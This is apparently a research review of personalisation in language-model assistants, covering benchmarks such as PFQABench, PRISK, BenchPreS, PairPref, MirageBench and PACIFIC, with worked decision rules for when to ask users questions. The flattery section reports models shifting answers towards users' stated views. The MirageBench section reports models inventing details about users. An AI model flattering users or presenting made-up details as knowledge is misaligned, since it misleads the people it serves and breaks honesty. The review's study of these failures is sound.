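Months of conversations on the same subject as the question distract a model more than a list of five preferences does. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, built a test called PFQABench around this harder case. Half of its 1,000 questions are personal and can be answered only from the user's past chats. The other half are factual questions with the same answer for everyone. For each user, the researchers chose factual questions that were close in subject to the user's chats but could not be answered from them.

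The researchers tested three small models, each with four ways of supplying the chat history, such as retrieved chats or a summary. Accuracy on the factual questions ranged from 8.8% to 40.4%. These figures describe a worst case because of both how the researchers chose the questions and how they worded some of the prompts. The prompts for retrieved chats told the models to answer "based on the relevant chat history", so a model that looked for the answer there was following instructions.

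Sun and colleagues' remedy changes the model's internal activity while it answers. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. Let $h(x)$ be the list at one layer for the question $x$ alone, and $h(x,u)$ the list when the input also contains the user's history $u$. The effect of the history at that layer is the difference:

$$v_u = h(x,u) - h(x)$$

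A small classifier uses $h(x,u)$ to estimate the probability that the history is distorting a factual answer. In the hard version, if this probability passes a threshold, the system subtracts $v_u$, which leaves $h(x)$, the representation without the history. The soft version shifts $h(x,u)$ slightly towards values typical of factual answers, or of personal answers when the estimated risk is low. The mixed version makes the slight shift when the risk is low and subtracts $v_u$ when it is high.

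For Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved chats, accuracy changed as follows:

| Method | Personal questions | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 35.6% | 8.8% |
| Soft | 36.0% | 31.2% |
| Hard | 25.6% | 80.8% |
| Mixed | 34.8% | 80.4% |

Most of the gain in factual accuracy comes from removing the user's history altogether, so the method depends on correctly identifying when to remove it. The classifier's task may have been easy, because it was trained on trivia questions and questions about the user's own past, which look quite different. A harder test would be a request for exercise advice from someone with a bad knee, where the history matters to only part of the answer. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for models such as GPT or Claude.

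The researchers also had small models play pupils and learn facts from larger models. Pupils with personalised teachers scored 10.5% lower on average than pupils with ordinary ones. But the prompts also told the ordinary teachers to explain in detail, step by step, and the personalised teachers to be concise, so brevity may explain some of the gap. The history probably explains some of it too, since steering the personalised teachers raised the pupils' scores by 7.0% on average.

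### Narrower answers and flattery

Newer models seem to lose little factual accuracy when given irrelevant information, but the other two harms are large. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* measured them with a test called PRISK on 13 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered with no information about the user, with a profile, with retrieved memories, and with both. The profile listed ten attributes, such as age, profession, health and a stated preference.

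PRISK gives each model three scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better. For irrelevant references, a judge model rates how free an answer is of needless remarks about the user. For narrowing, the researchers pooled the options that a model suggested to 50 simulated users, marked which ones would be useful to each user, and measured what share of the useful options the answer included. For flattery, a judge model compares the answer with a general one and rates how little it shifts towards the user's views.

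The averages over the 13 models were:

| Score | No user information | Profile and memories | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from irrelevant references | 99.9 | 54.0 | 45.9 |
| Useful options included | 81.3 | 39.6 | 41.7 |
| Resistance to flattery | 86.9 | 25.3 | 61.7 |

The paper reports the last column as average degradations of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7%. These are differences in points on three separate scales, and none of them measures the share of answers that became false. On three standard tests of reasoning and knowledge, adding a profile lowered accuracy by at most 4.3%.

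Many of the irrelevant references are harmless. When a simulated retired police officer asked about GDP, Claude Haiku 4.5 defined it correctly, then compared it to crime statistics because of the user's background. Models varied widely on this score. Given both the profile and memories, GPT-5.4-mini scored 96.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6.

Narrowing is harder for users to notice because they don't see the options the model left out. The useful options it omitted depended partly on the user's gender, age and physical health, and the researchers found that these omissions reinforced social stereotypes. However, the score counts every missing option as a loss, even though some users would rather have five good suggestions than fifteen.

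The evidence on flattery is stronger because the researchers reversed the preference in the profile. After the reversal, 94.8% of the answers switched to the opposite position. Models also flatter users when given no profile. When forum readers had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash sided with the writer 67.5% of the time without a profile, and more often with one.

Profiles caused most of the harm. With memories alone, the score for irrelevant references stayed above 84 for every model. This may be partly because the system retrieved memories only for questions it classified as needing them, whereas the profile was always in the input.

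The researchers then had models consider, before answering, whether they needed the user information. This raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant references from 15.6 to 91.0, but helped much less with the other two harms. GPT-5.4-mini's share of useful options rose only from 39.1% to 45.4%, compared with 86.5% without user information. Gemini 2.5 Flash's resistance to flattery rose from 14.9 to 34.0, compared with 99.8 without user information. Checking makes it easy for a model to remove a remark about police work, but doesn't reveal useful options that the model never came up with.

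In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) grouped memories by area of life instead of listing them together. Across seven models, their best layout reduced the leakage of memories from one area into answers about another by an average of 8.8%, without making the answers less useful.

### Leaving a stored preference unused

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models leave a preference unused when it doesn't fit, using formal messages to other people, such as a request to a court clerk for more time. Each of ten simulated users had five preferences about how the assistant writes, covering its role, format, tone, use of markers such as emojis, and what to call the user. Three annotators independently decided which preferences suited each of 39 tasks, and the researchers kept only the cases where all three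 agreed.

The misapplication rate is the share of unsuitable preferences that a model applies, and the appropriate application rate is the share of suitable ones that it applies. A perfect model would score 0% on the first and 100% on the second.

| Model | Misapplication | Appropriate application |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 88.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 53.0% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 87.3% |
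| Mistral 7B | 38.5% | 49.8% |

One model, writing to a bank for a user who liked humour, greeted the loan officer as "Financial Wizard". Having preferences in memory also made some messages achieve their basic purpose less fully. On a five-point scale measuring this, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 4.9 to 3.7, while GPT-5.2's stayed at about 4.9.

Yoon and colleagues conclude that models increase or decrease their use of all preferences together instead of selecting among them. Mistral 7B fits this description, since it applied fewer preferences, both suitable and unsuitable. But Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 applied suitable preferences almost equally often, while Gemini applied more than twice as many unsuitable ones. A model can therefore become more selective without losing much useful personalisation. Instructing Gemini 3 Pro to include only preferences that suit the task reduced its misapplication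 to 12.8%, while its appropriate application fell only to 84.9%. The same instruction helped DeepSeek V3.2 much less, lowering its misapplication from 61.2% to 40.7%.

The preferences in PairPref, the test that includes the coffee urn, concern what to recommend, and only the circumstances show whether they apply. The assistant can't rely on a familiar social rule, as it can when deciding whether to put a joke in a loan application. In one pair, the user thinks food is worth ordering only if it numbs the mouth, and asks "What should I order?" at a noodle place. If the user is eating alone from their own bowl, the assistant should suggest a hot pot with extra chillies. If the user is sharing the bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce, it should suggest something mild.

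When the eight models chose from four replies, Claude Opus 5 did best, choosing suitably in both situations in 66.4% of pairs, and Grok 4.6 did worst, at 23.6%. All eight did far worse when they wrote their own answers. Strict scoring could explain part of this gap, because even implicit reliance on the preference in a written answer counts as using it. For example, a mild soup with chilli oil on the side might suit both diners and still fail. Strict scoring would not explain answers like the one that sent a coffee drinker to another shop.

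Filtering preferences by relevance doesn't solve the problem. Lu and colleagues tried a filter that was given the preference, the request and the situation, and in 98.6% of pairs it classified the preference as relevant in both situations. This was right in a sense, since a taste for spicy food is always relevant to ordering noodles, but the assistant still has to decide whether to act on it. Retrieving memories by similarity cannot settle that, and giving the models five memories instead of 16 brought no consistent improvement.

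A stricter prompt, stating that a preference can be true but irrelevant, helped somewhat. GPT-6 Astra's success with written answers rose from 17.9% to 26.8%. When choosing among replies, Claude Opus 5 wrongly used the preference in 3.6% of cases, down from 11.5%. But seven of the eight models also became less likely to choose the preferred option when it was the right one.

### What is lost by personalising less

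These results suggest personalising less as a remedy. Users' ratings give this some support, since participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* liked answers less when the model personalised more strongly. But reducing personalisation in general also removes the preferences that matter.

PairPref shows how much is lost when models choose among replies without access to any memories. Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the preferred option only 2.4% of the time when it was unsuitable, down from 22.9%, but also only 39.7% of the time when it was suitable, down from 78.9%. For GPT-6 Astra, unsuitable choices fell from 14.7% to 2.2% and suitable ones from 71.2% to 32.5%. In PFQABench, Llama 3.1 8B lost more than a quarter of its correct answers to personal questions under the hard version of steering.

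*Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (2026) includes a prompt for deciding whether to keep a memory. The criteria are whether, without the memory, the answer might be wrong or incomplete given what the user has said, generic where it could have been tailored, inconsistent with a constraint the user has already set, or missing personalisation the user would reasonably expect. Sharing a topic with the request is not enough to keep a memory, but the prompt favours keeping it in close cases.

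Whether that is the right default depends on what each mistake costs. Let $q$ be the probability that a preference applies to a request, $B$ the benefit of using it if it does, and $C$ the cost of using it if it doesn't. Using the preference is worthwhile on average when $qB > (1-q)C$, or

$$q > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If a user with a peanut allergy asks for a menu, and overlooking the allergy would be 99 times as bad as mentioning it needlessly, the assistant should take the allergy into account whenever there is more than a 1% chance that it matters. A joke in a letter to a court needs a much higher threshold. If an unwelcome joke does nine times as much harm as a welcome one does good, the assistant should be at least 90% sure that the joke will be welcome before making it. Reducing all personalisation would make an unwelcome joke less likely, but it would also make the assistant more likely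 to overlook the allergy.

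## Incomplete preferences: inferring, asking or leaving open

An assistant can decide whether to apply a preference only if it knows of one, and when a user's preferences are incomplete, it often doesn't. Suppose someone who has used an assistant only for work emails asks it to plan a weekend in Lisbon. They may never have told it anything about travel. They may have revealed something indirectly, for example by complaining in one email about a conference hotel with 900 rooms. Or they may have no settled preference, because they have never taken a city break and don't know whether they would enjoy spending one in museums.

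The assistant can infer a preference and act on it, ask the user, or give a general answer that leaves the matter open. Rereading the emails might turn up the complaint about the hotel, and asking might bring out tastes the user never mentioned, but neither will uncover a preference the user doesn't have yet.

### When a question is worth asking

Let $p$ be the probability that the assistant's best guess is right, $L$ the loss if it is wrong, and $c$ the cost of a question in the user's time and patience. Acting on the guess loses $(1-p)L$ on average. If the user's reply would settle the matter, asking is better than guessing when

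$$c < (1-p)L$$

If the assistant is 60% confident and a mismatch carries a penalty of 1, it should ask when the penalty for asking is below 0.4. Higher stakes raise that limit. For a non-refundable hotel booking where a mismatch carries a penalty of 10, the limit is 4. If asking always carries a penalty of 0.1, the assistant should ask when its confidence is below 90% for the ordinary mismatch, below 99% for the hotel, and below 50% for a trivial choice where a mismatch carries a penalty of 0.2.

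A general answer also has a loss, $g$, because it suits nobody perfectly. For example, a Lisbon plan with a museum in the morning and a beach in the afternoon might have a loss of 0.25 for every user. The assistant should choose whichever has the smallest loss: guessing, $(1-p)L$; asking, $c$; or giving a general answer, $g$. If $c$ is 0.3 and $(1-p)L$ is also above 0.25, it should give the mixed plan. A hotel booking allows no such compromise, since the user can only sleep in one room.

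The limit of 0.4 assumes that the user's reply is always right. If replies are right only 80% of the time, as the retest of people's judgements suggested, asking still leaves a 20% chance of a mismatch, and the limit falls to 0.2. If they are right less than 60% of the time, the assistant does better to stick to its guess. The limit rises when one reply serves several requests. With perfectly reliable replies, a question with a burden of 0.5 is not worth asking for one weekend but is worth asking for two, provided the preference holds for both.

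Whether a model should guess or ask also depends on how easily the user can undo a mistake. If a wrong guess only means that the user has to send a correction, and correcting takes no more effort than answering a question, guessing is at least as good as asking. At 60% confidence, only 40% of users have to write anything. This applies to recipes and first drafts, but not to booked flights or sent emails.

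### Preferences that users only hint at

The confidence $p$ depends partly on how well a model picks up hints. In the test by Guo and colleagues, simulated users express each preference in four ways. A user who prefers dance classes to the gym might say so outright, mention it during a longer conversation about something else, or only imply it, for example by wondering how anyone can face a treadmill every day. In the least direct form, the preference emerges over several conversations, as the user is willing to try the gym, later admits to not sticking with it, and finally reports enjoying a dance class.

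The hints contain enough information to infer the preference. People who saw only the relevant conversations chose the answer that fitted the preference from four options 98% of the time for implied preferences and 96% of the time for those that emerged from experience. The multiple-choice format makes the task look easier than it is, since Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 56% without seeing any conversation, compared with 25% for random guessing. But on a true-or-false version, the same model scored at least 95% with the conversation and only 55% without it.

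Models do worse when they have to find the hint in a long history and use it in an answer of their own. In a small experiment with histories of about 142,000 tokens, Guo and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B help from either a similarity search over past conversations or the memory system Mem0. A judge model rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer took account of the preference:

| How the user expressed the preference | Similarity search | Mem0 |
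|---|---|---|
| Stated directly | 4.45 | 4.48 |
| Implied by wording | 3.89 | 4.22 |
| Emerged from experience | 3.70 | 4.29 |

Similarity search's performance drops most when the evidence is spread across several conversations. A request for exercise ideas could easily retrieve the conversation in which the user was willing to try the gym but miss the later one about dancing. Mem0 combines evidence from several conversations as it stores them, which probably explains why its performance drops less.

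Without such help, GPT-5 also did worse with hints than with direct statements, but Llama 3.3 70B did not do significantly worse. Guo and colleagues suspect that models like Llama rarely looked for preferences in the first place.

The test also includes preferences that the user never expresses but that supposedly follow from others, and models did worse on these. Some of the inferences are doubtful. One simulated user who likes street food, quirky hotels and unconventional make-up is therefore supposed to prefer independent films to blockbusters. Guo and colleagues' own criteria limit such inferences to neighbouring areas of life, and films have little to do with street food, so a model that doesn't make this inference may just be cautious.

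### Details that the model makes up

Models also make the opposite mistake of treating guesses about a user as knowledge. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) measured this in *The Personalization Mirage* with a test called MirageBench. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users, typically covering the user's job and a hobby or two, and set six tasks, such as writing a dating profile or choosing a birthday present. Claude Opus 4.7 then extracted 143,616 claims about the users from the answers and sorted them into four categories. A human annotator sorted 400 of the claims and agreed with Claude 95% of the time on whether a claim was acceptable.

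| Category | Example | Average share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded: restates a fact | Enjoys rock climbing, from "I went rock climbing last weekend and it was amazing!" | 25.9% |
| Reasonable: one common-sense step from a fact | May be a night owl, from watching anime until 4 a.m. | 32.5% |
| Stereotype: relies on a group the user belongs to | Has a modern, functional flat, because the user is a software engineer | 10.5% |
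| Fabricated: has no support in the facts | Wants a partner who shares a passion for adventure, from rock climbing and owning a cat | 31.1% |

The paper groups the last two categories as over-inference, which averaged 41.6% of claims and ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B.

Here, a claim counts as fabricated if it is unsupported, even if it happens to match the user's full profile, which the models never saw. The tasks also encourage invention. One asks the model to guess what the user's home looks like, and 57.8% of the claims in those answers were over-inferences. The figure was 48.2% for the recommendation letter, which needs achievements that three casual remarks cannot supply, and 27.0% for the birthday present, where a model can build on a stated hobby. The birthday present figure is probably the best guide to everyday recommendations.

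The models seem able to recognise a weak inference when that is their only task. When the researchers asked them to list what they could infer from the same three facts, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the claims incorrect. The paper compares this directly with the 41.6%, but an unsupported claim is not necessarily incorrect, so the real gap may be smaller.

Made-up details undermine the rule for asking because they inflate $p$. An assistant that is 90% sure but right only 60% of the time will reject any question whose burden exceeds 0.1, even though the answer is worth 0.4. Models' estimates of their own guesswork are a poor guide to which model guesses least. Qwen3-8B classed 13.0% of its claims as over-inferences, while the judge classed 48.7% that way. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 58.2% and 43.1%. Across the 12 models, those that reported less over-inference tended to show more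 of it in the judge's assessment, although with so few models this could be chance. Within most models, the self-assessment did help to identify the worst answers, so a developer could use it after calibrating it for that model.

Guesses about a user can also accumulate in memory. In a pilot with two simulated users, Sun and colleagues had each model update a user profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from about 18 inferred attributes to 125. The prompt encouraged this growth by telling models to keep entries unless a new message contradicted them, but GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after the user described visiting a big city for the first time. GPT-5.4-nano's profiles stayed at about 15 attributes because it replaced most entries each round.

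The researchers recommend labelling each stored item as stated by the user, inferred from identifiable evidence, or generated without evidence. An assistant planning the Lisbon weekend could then rely on "dislikes large hotels" if the user had said it, but check first if a model had inferred it from one complaint. The researchers did not test whether such labels improve answers.

### What models find out by asking

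Asking avoids these guesses, but a model has to know what to ask. Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, using simulated users who answer truthfully but volunteer nothing. The three tasks are to identify a hidden object in a game of Twenty Questions, to answer a request from a user with one to three hidden preferences, and to summarise a text for a user with hidden preferences about the summary. After each reply from the user, the model produces a complete answer, and a judge model checks whether it satisfies every preference. The conversation ends when an answer passes, or after ten questions (20 in the game).

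The four models in the test, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, are small and old, so the differences between topics are more informative than the success rates themselves. These are averages over the four models for the request task, with a failure counted as ten questions:

| Topic | Success, one preference | Success, three preferences | Questions, one preference | Questions, three preferences |
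|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 98% | 91% | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Personal finance | 83% | 81% | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Pets | 86% | 69% | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| Restaurants when travelling | 83% | 39% | 3.9 | 7.6 |
| Shopping | 62% | 32% | 6.1 | 8.4 |

For summaries with three hidden preferences, success ranged from 44% to 93%, depending on the model and the type of text. In the game, success depended heavily on whether the model was given the object's category. Claude 3.5 Haiku identified 90% of fruits when given the category and 7% without it. Real requests fall somewhere between these conditions. For example, a request for a restaurant suggests some likely preferences without listing them.

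How soon a model learned a preference depended on the order of its questions. A simulated user who avoided spicy food asked for restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, restaurant style and then dietary restrictions, so it learned of the preference from its third question. When the user expressed interest in Indian food, Qwen2.5 7B asked about regions, local dishes and festivals, and did not ask about dietary restrictions until its fifth question. Even after finding a preference, the models often contradicted it later in the conversation or applied it only in part.

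The judge, GPT-4o, followed its instructions in only 74% of the conversations that other models checked. It assessed a new answer after every question and stopped at the first success, so it had up to ten chances to wrongly pass an answer. Some of the success rates may therefore be too high.

Users can also correct an answer instead of replying to a question. When Tsaknakis and colleagues let simulated users comment on a draft summary, GPT-4o-mini's success on patents rose from 64% to 100%. The researchers consider this unrealistic because real users rarely put in that much effort. Still, people often find it easier to notice what is wrong with a draft than to list their requirements in advance.

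*PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also measured how much one correction helps. It simulated ten users with long histories and had GPT-4o-mini answer their requests with the help of six memory systems and one plain similarity search. If an answer didn't meet the user's preferences, the simulated user said what was missing. For requests about a single area of life, 46% to 55% of first answers succeeded, and 78% to 83% succeeded after at most one correction. For requests that combined several areas, such as a trip that also involved restaurants and a calendar, the figures were 20% to 33% and 53% to 66%. The simulated users knew exactly what they wanted and could say so, which makes their corrections unusually helpful.

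PERMA also tests requests with missing information. In one conversation, the user asks for advice on "that game", the assistant asks which one, and the user names *The Witcher 3*. Because the assistant in the history has already asked, this tests whether a memory system can learn from a conversation that began vaguely, not whether a model knows when to ask. The main results combine such omissions with four other kinds of disturbance, including changes of subject and slang, so they don't show the effect of missing information alone. Together, the disturbances had little effect on most models. Among the memory systems, multiple-choice accuracy rose from 81.1% to 85.3% for MemOS and fell from 73.3% to 68.3% for Memobase. Liu and colleagues suggest that a clarification or a change of mind can make the preference stand out more.

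### Choosing the most informative question

A badly chosen question wastes the user's time and can make the answer worse. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of leading models, in which 29% of attempts to find out a user's preferences led to answers that suited the user less well than a generic answer. The paper's own method, CAPE, is for users about whom the assistant knows nothing. It uses a reply about one preference as evidence about others, because preferences tend to go together.

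The system learns these connections from other people's complete preference profiles before it interacts with the new user. Suppose half of those people like casual explanations and half like formal ones. A conversational tone appeals to 90% of the first group and 20% of the second, while worked examples appeal to 60% of the first and 40% of the second.

The system then picks the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty the most. It measures uncertainty in bits. Whether this user is casual or formal is as uncertain as a fair coin toss, which is one bit. Asking about tone would remove 0.40 bits on average and asking about examples only 0.03, so the system asks about tone.

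After the reply, the system updates its estimate with Bayes' rule:

$$P(z \mid H_t) \propto P(v_t \mid a_t, z)\,P(z \mid H_{t-1})$$

Here $z$ is the kind of user, $a_t$ is the question, $v_t$ is the reply, and $H_t$ is everything the user has said so far. If the user doesn't want a conversational tone, the probability that they are a formal user rises from 50% to $0.8/(0.8+0.1) = 89\%$. That changes the predictions for preferences the system hasn't asked about. If 80% of formal users and 10% of casual ones want precise definitions, the probability that this user wants them rises from 45% to 72%. The system then uses the updated probabilities to choose its next question, and repeats this until it has reached its quota of questions.

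In one of the paper's examples, two users ask why someone might walk to work, and both get a question about tone. The user who wants a conversational tone then gets a question about humour, while the one who rejects it gets a question about formal definitions. Bose and colleagues' main version uses linear regression instead of distinct user types, predicting each preference from a weighted sum of the replies so far.

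CAPE was tested on medical, mathematical, social and common-sense problems, with simulated users who each cared about two to four of some 20 to 30 possible features of an answer. The score is 0 for an answer written without knowing the user's preferences and 100 for one written with the user's complete profile. After asking five questions, CAPE averaged 80.8, while a language model trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for good final answers averaged 68.5. On the mathematical problems, that model had learned to ask every user the same questions.

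But an answer written for the average user, without asking any questions, scored 75.5. Asking five questions therefore added about 5 points, or one point per question, which may not justify the interruption for a routine request. The gain probably varies widely between users, since a question helps little when someone's tastes are typical and much more when they are unusual. Most of the benefit came from the learned connections rather than the choice of questions. Five random questions closed 21% of the gap between the average-user answer and the perfect one, compared with 24% for five questions chosen adaptively.

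Like the stereotypes in MirageBench, CAPE's predictions fill gaps in what is known about one person with what is true of many. But CAPE keeps each prediction as a probability that the person's next reply can change, whereas a line in a stored profile reads like a fact. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that CAPE's connections can still carry social biases from the people whose profiles it learned from. Their simulated users never give careless or inconsistent replies, so the gains may be smaller with real people.

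### When there is no preference to find

None of these methods helps users who have not yet formed a preference, a limitation that Bose and colleagues state. Such users may still answer a question. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people sometimes give ratings with no opinion behind them. If an assistant stores such an answer, its record of the user's preferences becomes misleading rather than just incomplete.

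A general answer is usually better here, especially one that helps the user find out what they like. For the Lisbon weekend, the assistant could suggest one museum on the first morning and leave the second day free, so the user can decide how to spend it after trying one. Their choice for the second day would be better evidence of what they like than anything they could have said in advance. The user who ended up in the dance class, if asked in the first conversation, would have honestly said that the gym sounded fine.

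## Personality as a guide to unreliable preferences

When a user's signals are missing, mistaken or out of date, an assistant could rely on the user's more stable characteristics. Someone who has forgotten a friend's views on hotels may still suggest a small one because the friend generally avoids crowds. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discern the Traits Influencing Your Preferences?*, propose that assistants use the Big Five personality traits in this way. They argue that these traits are stable and shape preferences in many areas of life, and that a model can infer them from a user's past remarks. If so, an assistant should answer better when it selects the stored preferences that fit the user's personality.

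Studies of real people have tested whether personality traits last, predict tastes, and can be detected by models. The researchers' own dataset, PACIFIC, tests whether preferences consistent with a person's traits lead to better answers, but no real users took part in it.

### Lasting traits, weak links to taste

Most of this evidence comes as correlations. A correlation, $r$, is 0 when two measures have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly. If both measures follow a joint bell curve, the chance that someone above average on one is also above average on the other is

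$$P(\text{same side}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

This gives 50% for a correlation of 0, which is no better than a coin toss, and 60% for a correlation of 0.30.

Personality traits are fairly stable. Atherton, Sutin and colleagues (2021), in *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife*, gave 1,110 Mexican-origin adults a personality questionnaire up to six times over 12 years. Correlations between people's earlier and later standing ranged from 0.66 to 0.80, so someone above average on a trait had a 73% to 80% chance of still being above average later. Younger people may change more. In *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?*, the average correlation over six years was 0.56, which corresponds to a 69% chance, and the students as a group became markedly more agreeable. People tend to overestimate how stable traits are, according to *Personality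 traits are less stable than people think*, where laypeople expected the Big Five to change less over a lifetime than income, health or exercise habits. Still, traits change little over a few years, and an assistant's memories rarely go back further than that.

A stable trait does not guarantee a stable preference. A new baby can end someone's taste for late concerts without making them less extraverted. The link between traits and tastes is also weak at any one time. *Musical Preferences are Linked to Cognitive Styles* reviews a decade of research in which open people tended to like blues, jazz and classical music, and extraverted people tended to like pop and dance music. The pattern recurs across countries, but the correlations are below 0.30. In *Music Preferences and Personality in Brazilians*, the strongest correlation was 0.232, between intellect (roughly, openness) and liking classical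 and ethnic music. An assistant that used this link to guess whether someone likes such music more than average would be right 57% of the time.

Evidence on visual taste is mixed. Capitani, Bianchi and Burro (2026), in *Does Your Hat Speak Your Mind?*, asked 539 Italian adults to rate pictures of hats and found significant associations with all five traits, but in a sample that large, even a correlation below 0.1 can be statistically significant. In *Interactive room design as a tool for understanding form and style preferences*, the five traits together did not significantly predict whether 100 participants chose curved or modern furnishings. They accounted for 7.6% of the variation in the choice of curved items and 3.3% in the choice of modern ones, or about 3% and zero after a standard correction for the number of predictors.

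### Reading traits from what people write

Models detect personality from text about as weakly as personality predicts taste. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites a study by Peters and Matz in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred traits from Facebook posts. Their estimates correlated with people's own questionnaire scores at 0.29 to 0.33. The paper also cites another study, in which the correlations for written text were about 0.25 to 0.40.

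Conversation does not seem to help much. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (2025) tested three models on 555 interviews in which people reflected on recent emotional and social experiences, material that should be revealing. The models' estimates had a correlation of at most 0.27 with scores from a ten-question personality questionnaire. Averaging several runs would not help, because the models gave nearly the same estimates each time. The questionnaire may explain part of the weak result, since such a short test measures personality only roughly.

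The kind of conversation also matters. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) reviews an experiment in which correlations reached about 0.44 to 0.45 when the chatbot tried to assess the user's personality, and were lowest when it acted as an assistant. An assistant that mostly edits emails therefore has some of the least revealing evidence about the user's personality.

Inferring a trait from a user's writing and then a preference from the trait compounds the errors, so the final guess is unreliable when both links are weak. Suppose the writing correlates with a trait at 0.27, the trait correlates with a taste for jazz at 0.30, and the writing reveals nothing else about that taste. The writing then correlates with the taste at $0.27 \times 0.30 = 0.08$, and a guess based on it is right 53% of the time. Some preferences probably depend more on personality. Whether someone likes standing in a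 dense crowd, for instance, is close to what extraversion questionnaires cover.

### Selecting preferences by trait

PACIFIC contains 1,200 preferences on 20 topics, from cooking to moving house. Each preference has a question and four possible answers. In one case, the user enjoys live music only in a standing area close to the stage, and asks how to get tickets for a city festival. The right answer is a pass for the pit at the front. The wrong ones are a reserved seat in the grandstand, a cheap seat in the less crowded upper levels, and a private viewing lounge.

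Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the material, scored every preference and answer from 1 to 7 on each trait, and gave its confidence in each score. Scores above 4 count as high and scores below 4 as low, which makes ten trait directions across the five traits. Four of the traits are scored on the assumption that people want things that resemble them, so someone open seeks novelty and someone conscientious seeks structure. Neuroticism is scored on the assumption that people want what relieves their anxiety, so an anxious traveller prefers a safe three-hour layover, while a calm one prefers 45 minutes. Of the 1,200 preferences, 803 reflected a trait with a confidence of at least 0.7. Human annotators agreed with the trait labels for 95% of a sample of 200.

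Zhao, Li and colleagues then asked models the questions without showing them the preference that would reveal the answer. They compared four conditions: no preferences, five preferences from mixed traits, five that share the trait direction behind the right answer, and those same five "contaminated" with two from other traits. They also ran the conditions on PrefEval, the earlier test of whether models follow stated preferences.

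| Preferences in the input | Gemma-3-4B on PACIFIC | Gemini 2.5 Pro on PACIFIC | GPT-4o-mini on PACIFIC | Gemma-3-4B on PrefEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.75% | 38.0% | 50.5% | 46.25% |
| Mixed traits | 29.25% | 61.5% | 63.5% | 67.50% |
| Trait-aligned | 63.00% | 99.25% | 97.5% | 82.50% |
| Trait-aligned plus two others | 61.75% | 98.0% | 95.0% | 72.92% |

On PACIFIC, mixed preferences barely helped Gemma, a small model, while trait-aligned ones more than doubled its accuracy. The two stray preferences did little harm there, lowering accuracy from 63.00% to 61.75%. The percentages imply 400 answers per condition, so the difference is five answers. In a separate check on three parts of the dataset, the average drop was larger, from 64.1% to 58.7%.

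GPT-4o-mini scored 50.5% when given no preferences, about twice what random guessing would achieve. One possible reason is that the right answer may often be the odd one out, because the instructions for writing the test called for one answer that follows the preference and three that violate it. In the festival question, for example, three options avoid the crowd and one seeks it.

The first version of the paper reported a rise from 29.25% to 76% as its main result. To get 76%, the researchers looked up each question's trait direction in the dataset, selected five preferences with the same direction, and wrote the correct trait label in front of each. Selection alone took Gemma to 63%, and the labels added the other 13 points. An assistant talking to a real user would have neither the labels nor a dataset to look them up in. The labels also made no difference on PrefEval, where Gemma scored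 82.5% with or without them.

A model can be reminded to consider the personality that a user's preferences imply, which requires no personality labels. This reminder raised Gemma's score on PACIFIC from 63% to 67% but lowered Llama 3 8B's from 88.75% to 74.75%.

### Retrieval without labels

Zhao, Li and colleagues trained a retriever so that their method works without labels at the time of use. It works like the similarity search in a memory system, except that one small language model encodes the question and another encodes the preferences.

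An off-the-shelf retriever of this kind looks for shared subject matter. With it, Gemma scored 30.25%, about the same as with mixed preferences. The researchers therefore trained the retriever further on pairs of questions and preferences. A pair with the same trait direction counts as a match, even if the question is about concerts and the preference about holidays, and a pair with different traits counts as a mismatch. Training pulls matches together and pushes mismatches apart. In the usual form of this method, with one match and one mismatch per question, the penalty is

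$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(q,\,p^+)}}{e^{\text{sim}(q,\,p^+)} + e^{\text{sim}(q,\,p^-)}}$$

$\text{sim}$ is the similarity between the question $q$ and a preference, $p^+$ is the matching preference, and $p^-$ is the mismatched one. This is the Bradley–Terry penalty with similarities in place of scores.

After about an hour of training, the retriever raised Gemma's accuracy to 43%. This is well above 30.25%, but it closes only about two-fifths of the gap to the 63% Gemma reached with hand-picked preferences. The method also needs labels to train on.

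A deeper problem is that the retriever receives only the question, not who is asking it. Introverts and extraverts both ask how to get festival tickets. In PACIFIC, a question is associated with a trait only because Gemini wrote it to go with a particular preference, and the candidates come from the whole dataset instead of one user's history. The retriever may therefore have learned which topics and phrasings accompany which traits in Gemini's writing. For a real user, it would have to choose among one person's memories, and the experiment does not show whether it can.

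### Why models misread "low" traits

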